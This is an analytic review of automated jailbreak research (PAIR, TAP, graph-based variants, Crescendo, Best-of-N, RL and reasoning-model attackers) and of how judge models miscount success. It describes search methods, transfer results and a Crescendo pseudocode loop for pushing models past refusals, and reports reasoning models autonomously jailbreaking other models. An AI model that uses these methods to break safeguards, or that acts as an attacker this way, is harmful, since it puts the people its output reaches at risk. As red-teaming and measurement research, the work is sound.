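In the kettle example, the question about the shop's quietest kettle gets a friendly answer, and the question about rivals gets a refusal. The judge's instructions are to give both replies a score of 1, because neither an irrelevant reply nor a refusal is a jailbreak. The program breaks ties arbitrarily, so it may keep the useless question about the quietest kettle and delete the useful one about rivals.

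Leaving an off-topic prompt in the history makes the attacker more likely to go off topic again at later levels, rather than helping it see its mistake and return to the objective. The researchers found that an off-topic prompt was up to 50% more likely to follow another off-topic prompt than to follow an on-topic one. Language models tend to continue the pattern of the text they are given, and here that text included the attacker's earlier off-topic prompts.

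The gain in success is still uncertain. Twelve percentage points is six requests out of 50, and a difference of that size could arise by chance. The average of 55.4 queries reported for the unpruned search is also hard to explain. That search failed on 14 requests, and if each failure had used 340 queries, the failures alone would have brought the average over all 50 requests to 95. Something besides the topic check must have shortened these searches, and the published algorithm does not show what. It may also have shortened the searches on Llama-2.

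Another test examined the other kind of pruning, in which the program keeps the leaves with the highest scores. The researchers replaced the judge's scale of 1 to 10 with a yes or no, which gave all failed prompts the same score and left the program no basis for choosing among them. TAP still succeeded on 86% of requests with 23.4 queries, about the same as before, so ranking the failures seems to have contributed little on this target. Panfilov and colleagues similarly found that the choice of judge inside the loop made no difference when an attack had many attempts. The benefit of a tree may come from trying several on-topic follow-ups to each failure, with the scores mainly determining when the program stops.

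TAP also seems to depend less than PAIR on examples written by people. With simpler attacker instructions that left out the detailed examples, TAP succeeded on 82% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo, although the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 35. In Chao and colleagues' test on Vicuna, removing the examples lowered PAIR's success rate by 17 points. The targets differ, so the comparison is rough, but branching may make up for weaker opening ideas by using more queries.

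### Transfer to other models

An attacker who cannot query a model many times might find a working prompt on another model and reuse it. To test this, the researchers took the prompts that had succeeded on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and Vicuna and sent each one to the other eight models. The percentages below are averages over those eight, with the number of prompts in brackets.

| Prompts found on | TAP | PAIR | GCG |
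|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% (42) | 48% (22) | not applicable |
| GPT-4 | 44% (45) | 46% (30) | not applicable |
| Vicuna-13B | 25% (49) | 16% (47) | 3.5% (50) |

The scoring was lenient. GPT-4 judged each result ten times, and the researchers counted a transfer if it called the result a jailbreak even once. The comparison between attacks is still fair, but the percentages are probably too high.

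Jailbreak prompts found on the GPT-4 models transferred to other models at almost the same rate whether TAP or PAIR had found them. TAP provided more working prompts for most of the other models because it had found more to begin with. For example, 34 of TAP's 42 prompts from GPT-4 Turbo also worked on GPT-4o, compared with 18 of PAIR's 22.

*Tree of Attacks* suggests that selection raises PAIR's transfer rate. If PAIR succeeds only on requests that are easy for any model to answer, its prompts will seem to transfer better than they do. The Vicuna results allow a test of this, because both attacks succeeded on nearly all 50 requests, so neither had an easier set. PAIR should therefore lose its advantage, and it does, with 16% of its prompts transferring compared with 25% of TAP's.

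Selection does not fully explain PAIR's higher transfer rate, though. Of the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, seven of PAIR's 22 also worked on Claude 3 Opus, compared with six of TAP's 42. There were only 50 requests in all, so TAP must have succeeded on at least 14 of the 22 that PAIR did. With that much overlap, an easier set of requests can raise PAIR's percentage but should not give it more successes than TAP. PAIR's wording may have suited Claude better, but with so few successes the difference could equally be chance.

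GCG's suffixes transferred worst. The researchers offer two possible reasons: companies had updated their models to resist such suffixes, and text without natural meaning is less likely to work on a different model. Lack of meaning alone does not easily explain the results on PaLM-2, where eight of GCG's 50 prompts worked, about the same rate as for PAIR's prompts from Vicuna. GCG did much worse on the four GPT models, with four successes in 200 attempts against 37 in 188 for PAIR, which fits the idea that OpenAI had updated its models. But GCG also did badly on Gemini Pro, with two successes in 50, so the evidence does not settle the matter.

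Whether a prompt transferred depended on the model it was first used to jailbreak, as well as the attack method. Of the 42 TAP prompts that jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo, 33 also worked on Vicuna, but only 16 of the 49 that jailbroke Vicuna worked on GPT-4 Turbo. Prompts that jailbreak a more resistant model are more likely to work on a weaker one than the other way around. No prompt from any of the three attacks transferred to Llama-2.

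Transferring prompts from another model was a poor substitute for searching directly on the most resistant models. Only five of the 45 prompts TAP found by attacking GPT-4 worked on Claude 3 Opus, but when TAP searched on Claude itself, it found jailbreaks for 60% of the requests. A static test that only reused the GPT-4 prompts would therefore have greatly understated what an adaptive attack could achieve.

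### Sharing findings between branches

In TAP, the attacker sees only the attempts that led to the current leaf. If an attempt in one branch shows that the chatbot will describe a rival's kettle, the attacker cannot use that discovery in another branch. The TAP researchers designed it this way so that separate branches could explore different strategies. In 2025, two groups instead let information pass between branches, which turns the tree into a graph.

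*Graph of Attacks* (Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody, 2025) describes a version called GoAT, in which the attacker can use recent attempts from neighbouring branches, as well as those that led to the current node, when it writes a new prompt. In one of the paper's examples, three prompts on separate branches failed, and a fourth that drew on all three succeeded.

GoAT also moves the main selection to before the query. A filter model gives each candidate a graded score for relevance to the objective, and the program sends only the ten best. GoAT therefore sends fewer messages per level than TAP, which can send up to 40.

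With Vicuna as the attacker, GoAT succeeded on 20% of the requests against Llama-2, compared with 4% for TAP. On GPT-4 the rates were closer, at 94% and 90%, and GoAT used more queries (34.3 compared with 28.8). Almost all the figures for TAP and PAIR match those in the original TAP paper, so Akbar-Tajari and colleagues apparently did not run the older attacks again. They also scored replies differently, using a version of GPT-4 from July 2024 as the judge and asking three people to decide unclear cases.

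GoAT's results for Claude 3 conflict. The main comparison reports a 68% success rate with an average of 109.3 queries, but a second table, on the choice of attacker model, reports 12% with 35.9 queries for what seems to be the same set-up. The average of 109.3 is also hard to reconcile with the algorithm, which sends at most ten messages in each of ten rounds, a maximum of 100. GoAT's claimed advantage on Claude is therefore unreliable.

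Changing the attacker model had a larger effect than changing the tree into a graph. When Akbar-Tajari and colleagues replaced Vicuna with Mixtral, GoAT's success rate on Llama-2 rose from 20% to 62%. On GPT-4, it fell slightly, to 90%, but the average number of queries dropped to 19.2. They did not report results for TAP with Mixtral, so it is unclear how much of the Llama-2 result depended on the graph.

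*Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) provides a better-controlled comparison. Its method, GAP, developed largely at Amazon, stores the highest-scoring attack paths in a common memory and shows the attacker the ten best when it writes a new prompt. The attacker therefore learns mainly from the most successful attempts anywhere in the search, whereas GoAT's learns from nearby failures. GAP also carries this memory from one forbidden request to the next.

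Schwartz and colleagues ran both GAP and TAP with Vicuna as the attacker on 50 requests:

| Target | GAP success | GAP mean queries | TAP success | TAP mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 14.2 | 78% | 26.3 |
| Gemma-9B | 96% | 6.7 | 74% | 14.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 96% | 11.6 | 96% | 16.4 |
| Average | 94.7% | 10.8 | 82.7% | 19.1 |

Sharing reduced the number of queries needed on all three targets and raised the success rate on two of them. With a much larger attacker, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters, GAP's average success rate rose further to 98.7%, with an average of 7.1 queries. None of the targets was among the most resistant models of the time, and the researchers did not test Llama-2 or Claude.

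The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from sharing between branches, because GAP's attacker could also use successful patterns from earlier requests, while TAP began each request without any. A tester who works through 50 requests benefits from both kinds of sharing. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer has no earlier requests to learn from, and would get only whatever benefit comes from sharing between branches.

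## Scoring success: what the judge gets wrong

PAIR and TAP stop as soon as the judge calls a reply a jailbreak, and their main experiments use the same verdicts to calculate the published success rate. An error by the judge therefore affects both the search and the reported result. Suppose the kitchenware chatbot names one of the shop's own kettles and the judge mistakes it for a rival's. This false positive ends the search with a useless prompt, and the tester records a success. In a false negative, the chatbot names a rival's kettle but the judge misses it. The attacker then gets a low score for a prompt that worked, and the tester records a failure unless a later prompt succeeds.

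### Six judges and three annotators

Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with three human annotators on 100 cases. The judges included GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo with scoring instructions, Meta's Llama Guard classifier, and the list of refusal phrases from the GCG research. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 88% of cases and wrongly labeled 16% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. Llama Guard agreed with them on 76% of cases. It wrongly labeled only 7% of the failed attempts but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks.

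These figures also show how far apart the two judges' success rates would have been. If the annotators counted h of the 100 cases as jailbreaks, Llama Guard's 24 errors must satisfy

0.47h + 0.07(100 − h) = 24

which gives h ≈ 42. GPT-4 would then have reported a success rate of about 49% and Llama Guard about 27%, on exactly the same replies.

Besides accepting nonsensical replies, the phrase list can reject real jailbreaks. It counts a complete answer as a refusal if the answer mentions that the act is illegal. The version that Chao and colleagues reprint also includes the word "creativity".

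### Errors over many tries

An attack that sends 90 queries per request gives the judge 90 chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed replies as successes, and its errors are independent, it will count 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, of requests as jailbroken even if every attempt failed.

The judge's false positives become a bigger problem as the query budget grows. Best-of-N jailbreaking allows 10,000 tries per request, and at that scale a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly mark 63% of requests as broken.

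Real errors are not independent, however. If Llama Guard's 7% false-positive rate applied to every try, it would have marked almost every request as jailbroken within 90 tries. Yet Chao and colleagues recorded no successes against one of the Claude models. With 100 requests and up to 90 queries for each, Llama Guard may have scored up to 9,000 replies without a false positive. Plain refusals are probably easy to recognise, and most false positives probably come from replies that discuss the forbidden subject without giving the forbidden help. A false-positive rate measured on one set of replies may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

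Repeated tries make false negatives less of a problem, the opposite of their effect on false positives. A judge that misses 47% of jailbreaks would miss two in a row 22% of the time and three in a row 10% of the time, again assuming independent errors. An attack that can find several working prompts will probably get one of them past a strict judge. For a search with many tries, a judge that misses some successes may therefore do less damage than one that reports false ones. Chao and colleagues wanted a judge that was conservative as well as accurate. They used GPT-4 in the first version of their paper and Llama Guard in the later one.

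*Tree of Attacks* reports that a poor judge can end the search too early. The researchers replaced GPT-4 inside TAP with cheaper judges, but still used GPT-4 to score the final results. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, and the average number of queries fell from 22.5 to 4.4, because GPT-3.5 declared false successes. A simple check for refusal phrases also led to a 4% success rate, for the same reason.

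With Llama Guard as the judge and no topic check, TAP succeeded on 26% of requests and used 78.7 queries on average. The fairest comparison is with the 72% it achieved with GPT-4 as the judge, also without the topic check.

Panfilov and colleagues found that the judge inside the loop made no difference when an attack had many attempts. That finding is probably compatible with the results above, because a judge both ranks failed attempts and decides when to stop the search. TAP was no less effective when its judge could not rank failures, but it became almost completely ineffective when the judge stopped the search too soon.

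### Why PAIR has two success rates on GPT-4

The reported success rates for PAIR on GPT-4 come from three experiments that differed in several ways:

| | PAIR paper, 2023 version | PAIR paper, 2024 version | TAP paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR's success rate | 62% | 48% | 60% |
| Requests | 50 from AdvBench | 100 from JailbreakBench | 50 from AdvBench |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Llama Guard | GPT-4 |
| Attacker | Vicuna | Mixtral | Vicuna |
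| Target | GPT-4 | GPT-4-0125-preview | GPT-4 (0613) |
| Maximum queries | 60 | 90 | 60 |

The TAP researchers used nearly the same set-up as the first PAIR paper and got nearly the same result. The 48% comes from a different experiment with a stricter judge, which should lower the success rate, and a larger budget and stronger attacker, which should raise it. The target was also a different model, which Chao and colleagues call GPT-4 Turbo elsewhere in their paper.

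The change of target model alone could explain the gap. In the TAP paper's tests, PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests with GPT-4 and 44% with an earlier preview of GPT-4 Turbo, using the same requests, attacker and judge for both. But when the researchers rated the replies themselves, the rates were 60% and 58%, so most of the apparent difference between the models came from the judge.

The human ratings also cast doubt on the 0% false-negative rate that *Tree of Attacks* reports for GPT-4 as a judge, alongside a false-positive rate of 13%. A judge with no false negatives would count at least as many jailbreaks as people find in the same replies, but on GPT-4 Turbo the judge gave PAIR a success rate of 44%, while the human raters gave it 58%. The raters may have applied a looser standard than the judge, which counted only a score of 10 as a jailbreak. They were stricter in other cases, such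 as on PaLM-2, where their ratings lowered TAP's success rate from 98% to 70%.

Chance could also explain the gap. With samples of 50 and 100 requests, the measured success rates of two equally strong attacks would differ by 12 points or more about one time in six.

### What the benchmarks of 2024 standardised

AdvBench, the source of the 50 requests in the table, has 520 requests, but many are near-duplicates. Chao and colleagues counted 24 that asked for instructions for building a bomb. An attack that succeeded at this one task would count as 24 successes, so they selected a more varied set of 50. Other researchers could make different selections and get different results from the same attack.

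Three benchmarks published in 2024 were meant to make results easier to compare. HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, has a test set of 400 requests, sorted by subject and type, and a classifier trained to score the replies. Some of the requests come with background text. The team also published 596 replies, each labelled by three people, which other researchers can use to check their own judges. JailbreakBench, which Chao and colleagues used for the 48% result, has 100 requests.

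StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues, is mainly about scoring. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) credits it with showing that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning the model did not refuse but said little of substance. The StrongREJECT judge can score a reply between 0 and 1, so a vague answer need not count as much as a detailed one.

The benchmarks gave researchers shared requests and judges, but two attacks were still not comparable if one had ten times the query budget of the other. If a shared judge was biased, every study that used it had the same bias.

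### Compliant answers and useful answers

Suppose the chatbot names a rival's kettle that doesn't exist. It has complied with the request, and a judge without knowledge of the market might give it a 10, even though the answer is wrong and useless to a customer. A correct answer can also be of little use, for example if it names only a manufacturer that makes 40 different kettles.

Most published success rates measure compliance. The scoring instructions for GPT-4 in PAIR and TAP mention accuracy and detail, but a general model may not be able to check whether a technical answer is correct. The first PAIR experiments and the TAP experiments also cut off the target's replies at 150 tokens, roughly 100 words. Replies that short could show that the target had begun to help, but not whether a long set of instructions would have been complete.

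Human labels can also be a poor measure of how much a jailbreak would help someone. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) told annotators to label a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. This is a reasonable way to test whether refusal training works, but it counts instructions that don't work as harmful. The paper also cites earlier research in which models gave harmful-sounding but misleading answers that fooled safety classifiers.

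Checking whether a forbidden answer is correct requires an expert and perhaps a dangerous experiment. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and compared the models' answers with the correct ones. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax.

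"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions and found that the jailbroken models consistently gave less useful answers. Every jailbreak worked on models set up to refuse math questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. A judge that measured only compliance would have counted these attacks as successful even though many of the answers were wrong.

The 92% is the largest loss found, and a refusal to do mathematics may not behave like a refusal to help with a weapon. The results also predate current models, which may lose less. Still, if an attack gets answers to 90 of 100 questions and half of those answers are wrong, only 45 answers could help anyone. Someone who lacks the expertise to answer the questions may also be unable to tell which 45 are right.

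### Testing the judges

By 2026, researchers were testing the judges in more detail. Gao ran four of them on HarmBench's 596 labelled replies. One was HarmBench's own classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models told to answer yes or no. The table gives each judge's precision, the share of its reported jailbreaks that people also counted as jailbreaks, and its recall, the share of real jailbreaks it found. The last column gives the success rate these figures imply.

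| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The human annotators counted about 45% of the replies as jailbreaks. For the same replies, a paper could have reported a success rate of 3% using the smallest Qwen model as its judge, or 53% using HarmBench's classifier.

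Gao then tested whether harmless text could change a verdict. Adding a sentence of refusal before a harmful reply reversed between 39% and 88% of the general models' correct verdicts, but almost none of the classifier's. The general models could make the same mistake in ordinary tests, since the model being tested may apologise and then answer anyway. The classifier was vulnerable to a different attack, which used its weights to find a misleading suffix and reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

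The three general models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so their low recall is weak evidence of how well a leading model would do as a judge. The HarmBench classifier, by contrast, had an overall accuracy of 90% on these replies.

Schwinn and colleagues tested the same classifier and three others and found much worse performance. They collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, including PAIR, GCG and Best-of-N. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

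The choice of replies probably explains much of the difference. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already rated harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest to judge, and left many replies that the judge had wrongly rated harmful. The coin-flip result therefore applies to these harder replies, and a judge's accuracy over a whole attack would be higher. But the harder replies determine the success rate, because an attack counts as successful if even one of them is judged harmful.

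Schwinn and colleagues found that Best-of-N benefited especially from false positives. An attack that produces thousands of replies has many chances to produce one that the judge wrongly counts as a success, even though nobody designed the attack to fool the judge. They recommend requiring several positive verdicts for each request before counting it as broken. They also published ReliableBench, a set of requests on which judges are more consistent, though it may leave out subjects that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda.

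Both studies also recommend correcting the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this would reduce a reported 50% to about 42%. The correction removes false positives but does not account for missed jailbreaks, as Gao notes.

The correction also fails when the target is much more resistant than the models used to measure the classifier's precision. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless replies. Suppose it scores 1,000 replies, of which 50 are real jailbreaks. If its error rates stayed the same, it would find 49 of these and wrongly flag 152 others, for a reported success rate of 20%. The correction would lower this to 17%, but the true rate is 5%. Researchers need to measure precision on replies from the attack and target they are testing.

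A language model used as a judge may also give different verdicts on the same reply. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines how a judge's verdicts vary with its temperature and the number of times it scores a reply, as well as the randomness in attacks such as PAIR and TAP. Asking a judge repeatedly helps if researchers take the majority verdict. If they count a reply as a success after any positive verdict, as in TAP's transfer tests, a 5% chance of a false positive grows to about 40% over ten verdicts.

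### Before comparing two success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both measure it accurately. They draw an analogy with medicine, where nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the three-year rate for an old one.

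A reader should therefore check what each study counted as a success, which requests it used, and what the attacker was allowed to do, including the query budget and whether each request got one try or many. The attacker model and the exact version and settings of the target also matter.

The reader should then check which judge scored the replies and whether it also chose which ones to submit for scoring. If it did, replies it wrongly rates as successes are more likely to reach the final count. A second judge, or human ratings of the final replies, can catch some of these errors.

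Comparing two models with the same judge can still be unfair. Suppose an attack really works on 30 of 100 requests with model A and 25 with model B. The judge counts all of these as successes, but it also wrongly counts 5% of the failures on A and 15% of those on B, because B discusses each request at length before declining. The reported rates would be about 34% for A and 36% for B, so B would look more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues found a real case in which changing the judge reversed which Claude model appeared more vulnerable.

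The number of requests limits how precise any comparison can be. A success rate of 60% on 50 requests has a usual 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, before counting any mistakes by the judge.

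## Stronger attackers: memory, conversation, training and reasoning

Akbar-Tajari and colleagues tripled their success rate on Llama-2 by changing only the attacker model. Other researchers have tried to improve the attacker while keeping the basic loop, in which the attacker writes a prompt, receives the reply and tries again. Some gave it a memory that lasts beyond a single request, or let it hold a conversation with the target. Others trained it on the results of its own attempts, or used a reasoning model as the attacker, which works through a problem privately before it answers.

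### A library of past strategies

PAIR starts each objective with no record of earlier ones. If its attacker discovers that the kitchenware chatbot will name a rival's kettle to someone who owns one, it has to rediscover this when the next objective involves a rival's toaster. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) finds strategies automatically, stores them in a library and combines them in later attacks. The library might record that the chatbot answers practical questions about a product the customer already owns, and the attacker could then try the same approach with toasters straight away.

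Building the library takes a lot of computation because several language models have to run together through many attempts. An attacker can skip this work by loading a library that someone else has built. A ready-made library would also help an attacker who wants only one forbidden answer and so has no earlier requests to learn from.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* describes its method as highly effective, but Panfilov and colleagues cite a direct comparison from 2025 in which TAP did better, although TAP stores nothing between requests.

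A simpler memory records how well each ready-made prompt has worked. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) does this with bandit algorithms, which divide an attacker's attempts between unfamiliar jailbreaks and the one that has worked best so far. The algorithms are named after slot machines, because a gambler choosing among machines faces the same choice.

In one test, the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks from the stock, leaving the ten weakest. Averaged over 15 targets, three bandit algorithms still succeeded on about 50% of requests, compared with about 20% for an attack that treated all the jailbreaks as equally promising. Training a model against the best-known jailbreaks may therefore protect it less than the success rates of the remaining ones suggest.

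### Attacks over several turns

PAIR's target receives every prompt in a new conversation. Crescendo, an attack by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, instead begins with harmless messages and moves towards the objective within one conversation. In the version that Panfilov and colleagues tested, a single conversation works like this:

```
Input: objective O, number of rounds R
T ← empty conversation, as the target sees it
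A ← empty history, as the attacker sees it
Repeat R times:
    Attacker summarises the last reply and writes message Q, given O and A
    Y ← target's reply to Q, given T
    Add the summary and Q to A
    If Y is a refusal, leave T as it was and start the next round
    Add Q and Y to T
    Add the judge's score for Y to A
```

Suppose the attacker asks the kitchenware chatbot how kettles keep out limescale, then which designs do this best, and then who makes the best one. The chatbot refuses the third question. The program removes that exchange from the conversation, so the refusal is no longer in the chatbot's input, and the attacker tries a different third question. The program can do this because software that calls a model usually sends the whole conversation with each new message and can leave parts out.

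The conversation lets the attacker build on the target's earlier answers, but the attacker uses some messages for preparation, and these have little chance of succeeding. Panfilov and colleagues allowed Crescendo three eight-round conversations and gave PAIR and TAP 25 messages each. Crescendo did worse than both overall, though it did better on some of the more resistant targets. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's strong results in the original research to using GPT-4 as the attacker. The open models in their study may have been less able to plan a conversation several steps ahead.

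GOAT, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester of Pavlova and colleagues (2024), also attacks through conversation. It is unrelated to GoAT, the graph search. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) point out that GOAT's instructions define the attack strategies in advance, which limits what the attacker can try. But a weak attacker may need such instructions, since PAIR did worse without its example prompts.

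### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker can also store what it learns in its own weights. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes many prompts, a judge scores the target's replies, and training adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. PAIR uses the same feedback but only adds it to the attacker's history.

The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes attackers of this kind, which Li and colleagues (2025) call investigator agents. It reports that the agents discovered readable strategies and had high success rates against frontier models. Even agents with one billion parameters broke much larger models, so a successful attacker doesn't need much computing power to run.

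Most of the work happens during training, which requires many queries to a target. Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence that attackers trained against one target often work poorly on newer ones, so an attacker may need retraining when the target changes. The judge's mistakes also matter more than in PAIR, where a false positive ends one search. In training, a false positive rewards the attacker for a useless prompt and makes similar prompts more likely.

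### The gap between attacker and target

Small models do much worse as attackers without special training. Panfilov and colleagues measured this with 22 open attackers from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The 29 targets included the original versions of such models and closed models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers removed the attacker models' safety training by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. At first, they often answered the forbidden request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target. Further training on ordinary instructions made this less frequent.

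The attacks were PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP. PAP tries 25 persuasive rewordings of a request without using feedback. Each attack could send up to 25 messages per request, for 50 HarmBench requests. HarmBench's classifier scored all the replies afterwards, so an unreliable judge inside the loop could not end a search early.

To measure capability, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. They converted each score p, written as a fraction, into its logit:

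logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and the logit increases without limit as the score approaches 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. It is positive when the attacker has the higher exam score. For each target, the researchers took the best result that each attacker achieved with any of the attacks, and fitted a straight line:

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

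The slope k shows how strongly success depends on the gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The median line across the targets, excluding the Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B, had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. It implies these success rates:

| Attacker's exam score | Against a target scoring 62% | Against a target scoring 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 1% |
| 62% | 31% | 5% |
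| 85% | 80% | 31% |

The best attacker in the study scored 62%, so the bottom row is an extrapolation. The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it gives the same success rate whenever they are equal.

The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the success rates on closed reasoning models that the researchers had left out of the fitting. These models were all more capable than every attacker, so the researchers could not check the curve's predictions for an attacker that is stronger than its target.

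The three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B resisted even much more capable attackers. Llama 2's general caution may explain its resistance, and Llama-3-8B appears to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models lacked this extra resistance and followed the general trend.

Some features of the experiment probably exaggerate the advantage of capable attackers. The researchers counted an attempt as a failure if the attacker did not write its prompt in the required format, and the smallest models often wrote incoherent or repetitive text once their safety training had been removed. Stronger attackers also had more ways to succeed. Against the closed targets, for example, only the most capable attackers ran TAP, and the rest used only PAIR.

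Attackers with higher exam scores also tend to succeed more often when PAIR is the only attack, but the trend is weaker. The rank correlation between an attacker's exam score and its average success rate was 0.67 for PAIR on a subset of the pairs, compared with more than 0.84 for the best result from any attack. The correlation for PAIR was similar, 0.62, on 50 requests from ClearHarm, a set designed to be unambiguously harmful. Every attacker did better on ClearHarm than on HarmBench, even though ClearHarm's requests concern catastrophic risks.

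Success correlated more strongly with the attackers' exam results in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers draw on an understanding of persuasion. The evidence for this is weak because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them, and a multiple-choice exam does not measure persuasion directly.

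### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether reasoning models could carry out an entire attack without tree search, training or human help along the way. They gave four reasoning models instructions containing a forbidden request and let each one talk to each of nine targets for ten turns. The targets saw the whole conversation but not the attackers' private drafts. The attackers sent 25,200 messages, covering 70 requests in seven categories.

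Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 5. A reply earned a 5 only if it gave detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. The researchers also rated 100 replies themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with the models'. They could not check whether all the harmful answers were correct.

The table shows the share of the 70 requests on which at least one of the four attackers got a 5 from the target:

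| Target | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

The study's best-known figure is an overall success rate of 97%, which means that at least one of the 36 combinations of attacker and target produced a jailbreak for 68 of the 70 requests. The success rate against a single model can be much lower. The four attackers jailbroke Claude 4 Sonnet on only two requests, even though together they could send it 40 messages for each request.

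Success varied almost as much between attackers as between targets. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%, but Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped after a success, in some cases because it recognised the harmful content and refused to continue, whereas Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

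To test whether the conversations caused the jailbreaks, the researchers also sent the 70 requests directly to the targets. The highest rate was 4%, on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 90% when the reasoning models attacked it. In a second control, they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker with the same instructions. On a random subset of the requests, only four of 900 replies (0.4%) scored a 5. With the reasoning models as attackers, at least 2.3% of replies in every category scored a 5.

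Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack, but they tested only one non-reasoning attacker, DeepSeek-V3, which is thin evidence. The results for Qwen3 235B also complicate that conclusion. Qwen3 does reason, but its average harm score was 0.55, lower than DeepSeek-V3's 0.89. Reasoning alone therefore does not make a model a good attacker, though it may improve one that is already good.

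The attack did not appear to work when the researchers gave the attacking models only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The full instructions, which the researchers refined through extensive testing, explained how to deal with refusals and suggested persuasive strategies. The models mostly used those strategies and added little of their own. They therefore took over the conversation from a person, but people still supplied much of the knowledge of how to persuade a target.

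### Sampling without an attacker model

Best-of-N jailbreaking, which relies on random changes to a request, has no attacker model. Hughes and colleagues found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the requests. When they showed the target models lists of successful and failed prompts, the models did not identify a difference between them. An attacker model would probably learn too little from such failures for a refinement loop to help.

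The benefit of extra tries depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* describes this with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The expected success rate after N tries is

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the Beta function. With α = 1 and β = 9, for example, the average chance per try is 10%, and the formula simplifies to N / (N + 9). The success rate is 74% after 25 tries and 92% after 100. If every request had exactly a 10% chance per try, the rates would be 93% and nearly 100%. Sampling soon breaks the easy requests, and the difficult ones remain.

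In this example, the share of unbroken requests falls roughly as 1/N when N is large, which is a power law. *Escaping Alignment* explains that averaging over requests with different chances of success can produce power laws. The curve Hughes and colleagues found therefore need not reflect any special property of language models.

A Beta distribution alone did not fit the results in *Depth, Not Breadth*. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try, while a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. The researchers therefore allowed some requests to have no chance of success, although the adjusted model still fitted poorly. If 30% of requests had no chance, more sampling could not raise the success rate above 70%, and breaking the rest would require a different kind of prompt. But 100 failures are too few to distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in 10,000.

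Best-of-N also shows that the capability gap is a limited measure of safety. It scrambles text and has no knowledge or powers of persuasion, yet with enough tries it succeeded on most requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Panfilov and colleagues' curve describes attacks with about 25 tries. A large gap may make each attempt unlikely to succeed but still leave the target vulnerable to an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

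### PAIR and TAP on newer models

Panfilov and colleagues also tested PAIR and TAP against models from 2025. TAP was the most successful of the four attacks overall, and PAIR came second, ahead of Crescendo and PAP. Their version of TAP was much smaller than the original, with four levels and a width of two. Their published algorithm also has no topic check, so TAP's lead over PAIR probably came from branching and continuing with the highest-scoring attempts.

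When the target was far more capable than the attacker, with a gap beyond −3.5, no success rate exceeded 20%. A gap of that size means the attacker scores 15% on the exam, only slightly above guessing, while the target scores about 85%. An attacker with a better model should do considerably better than the weakest attackers in the study.

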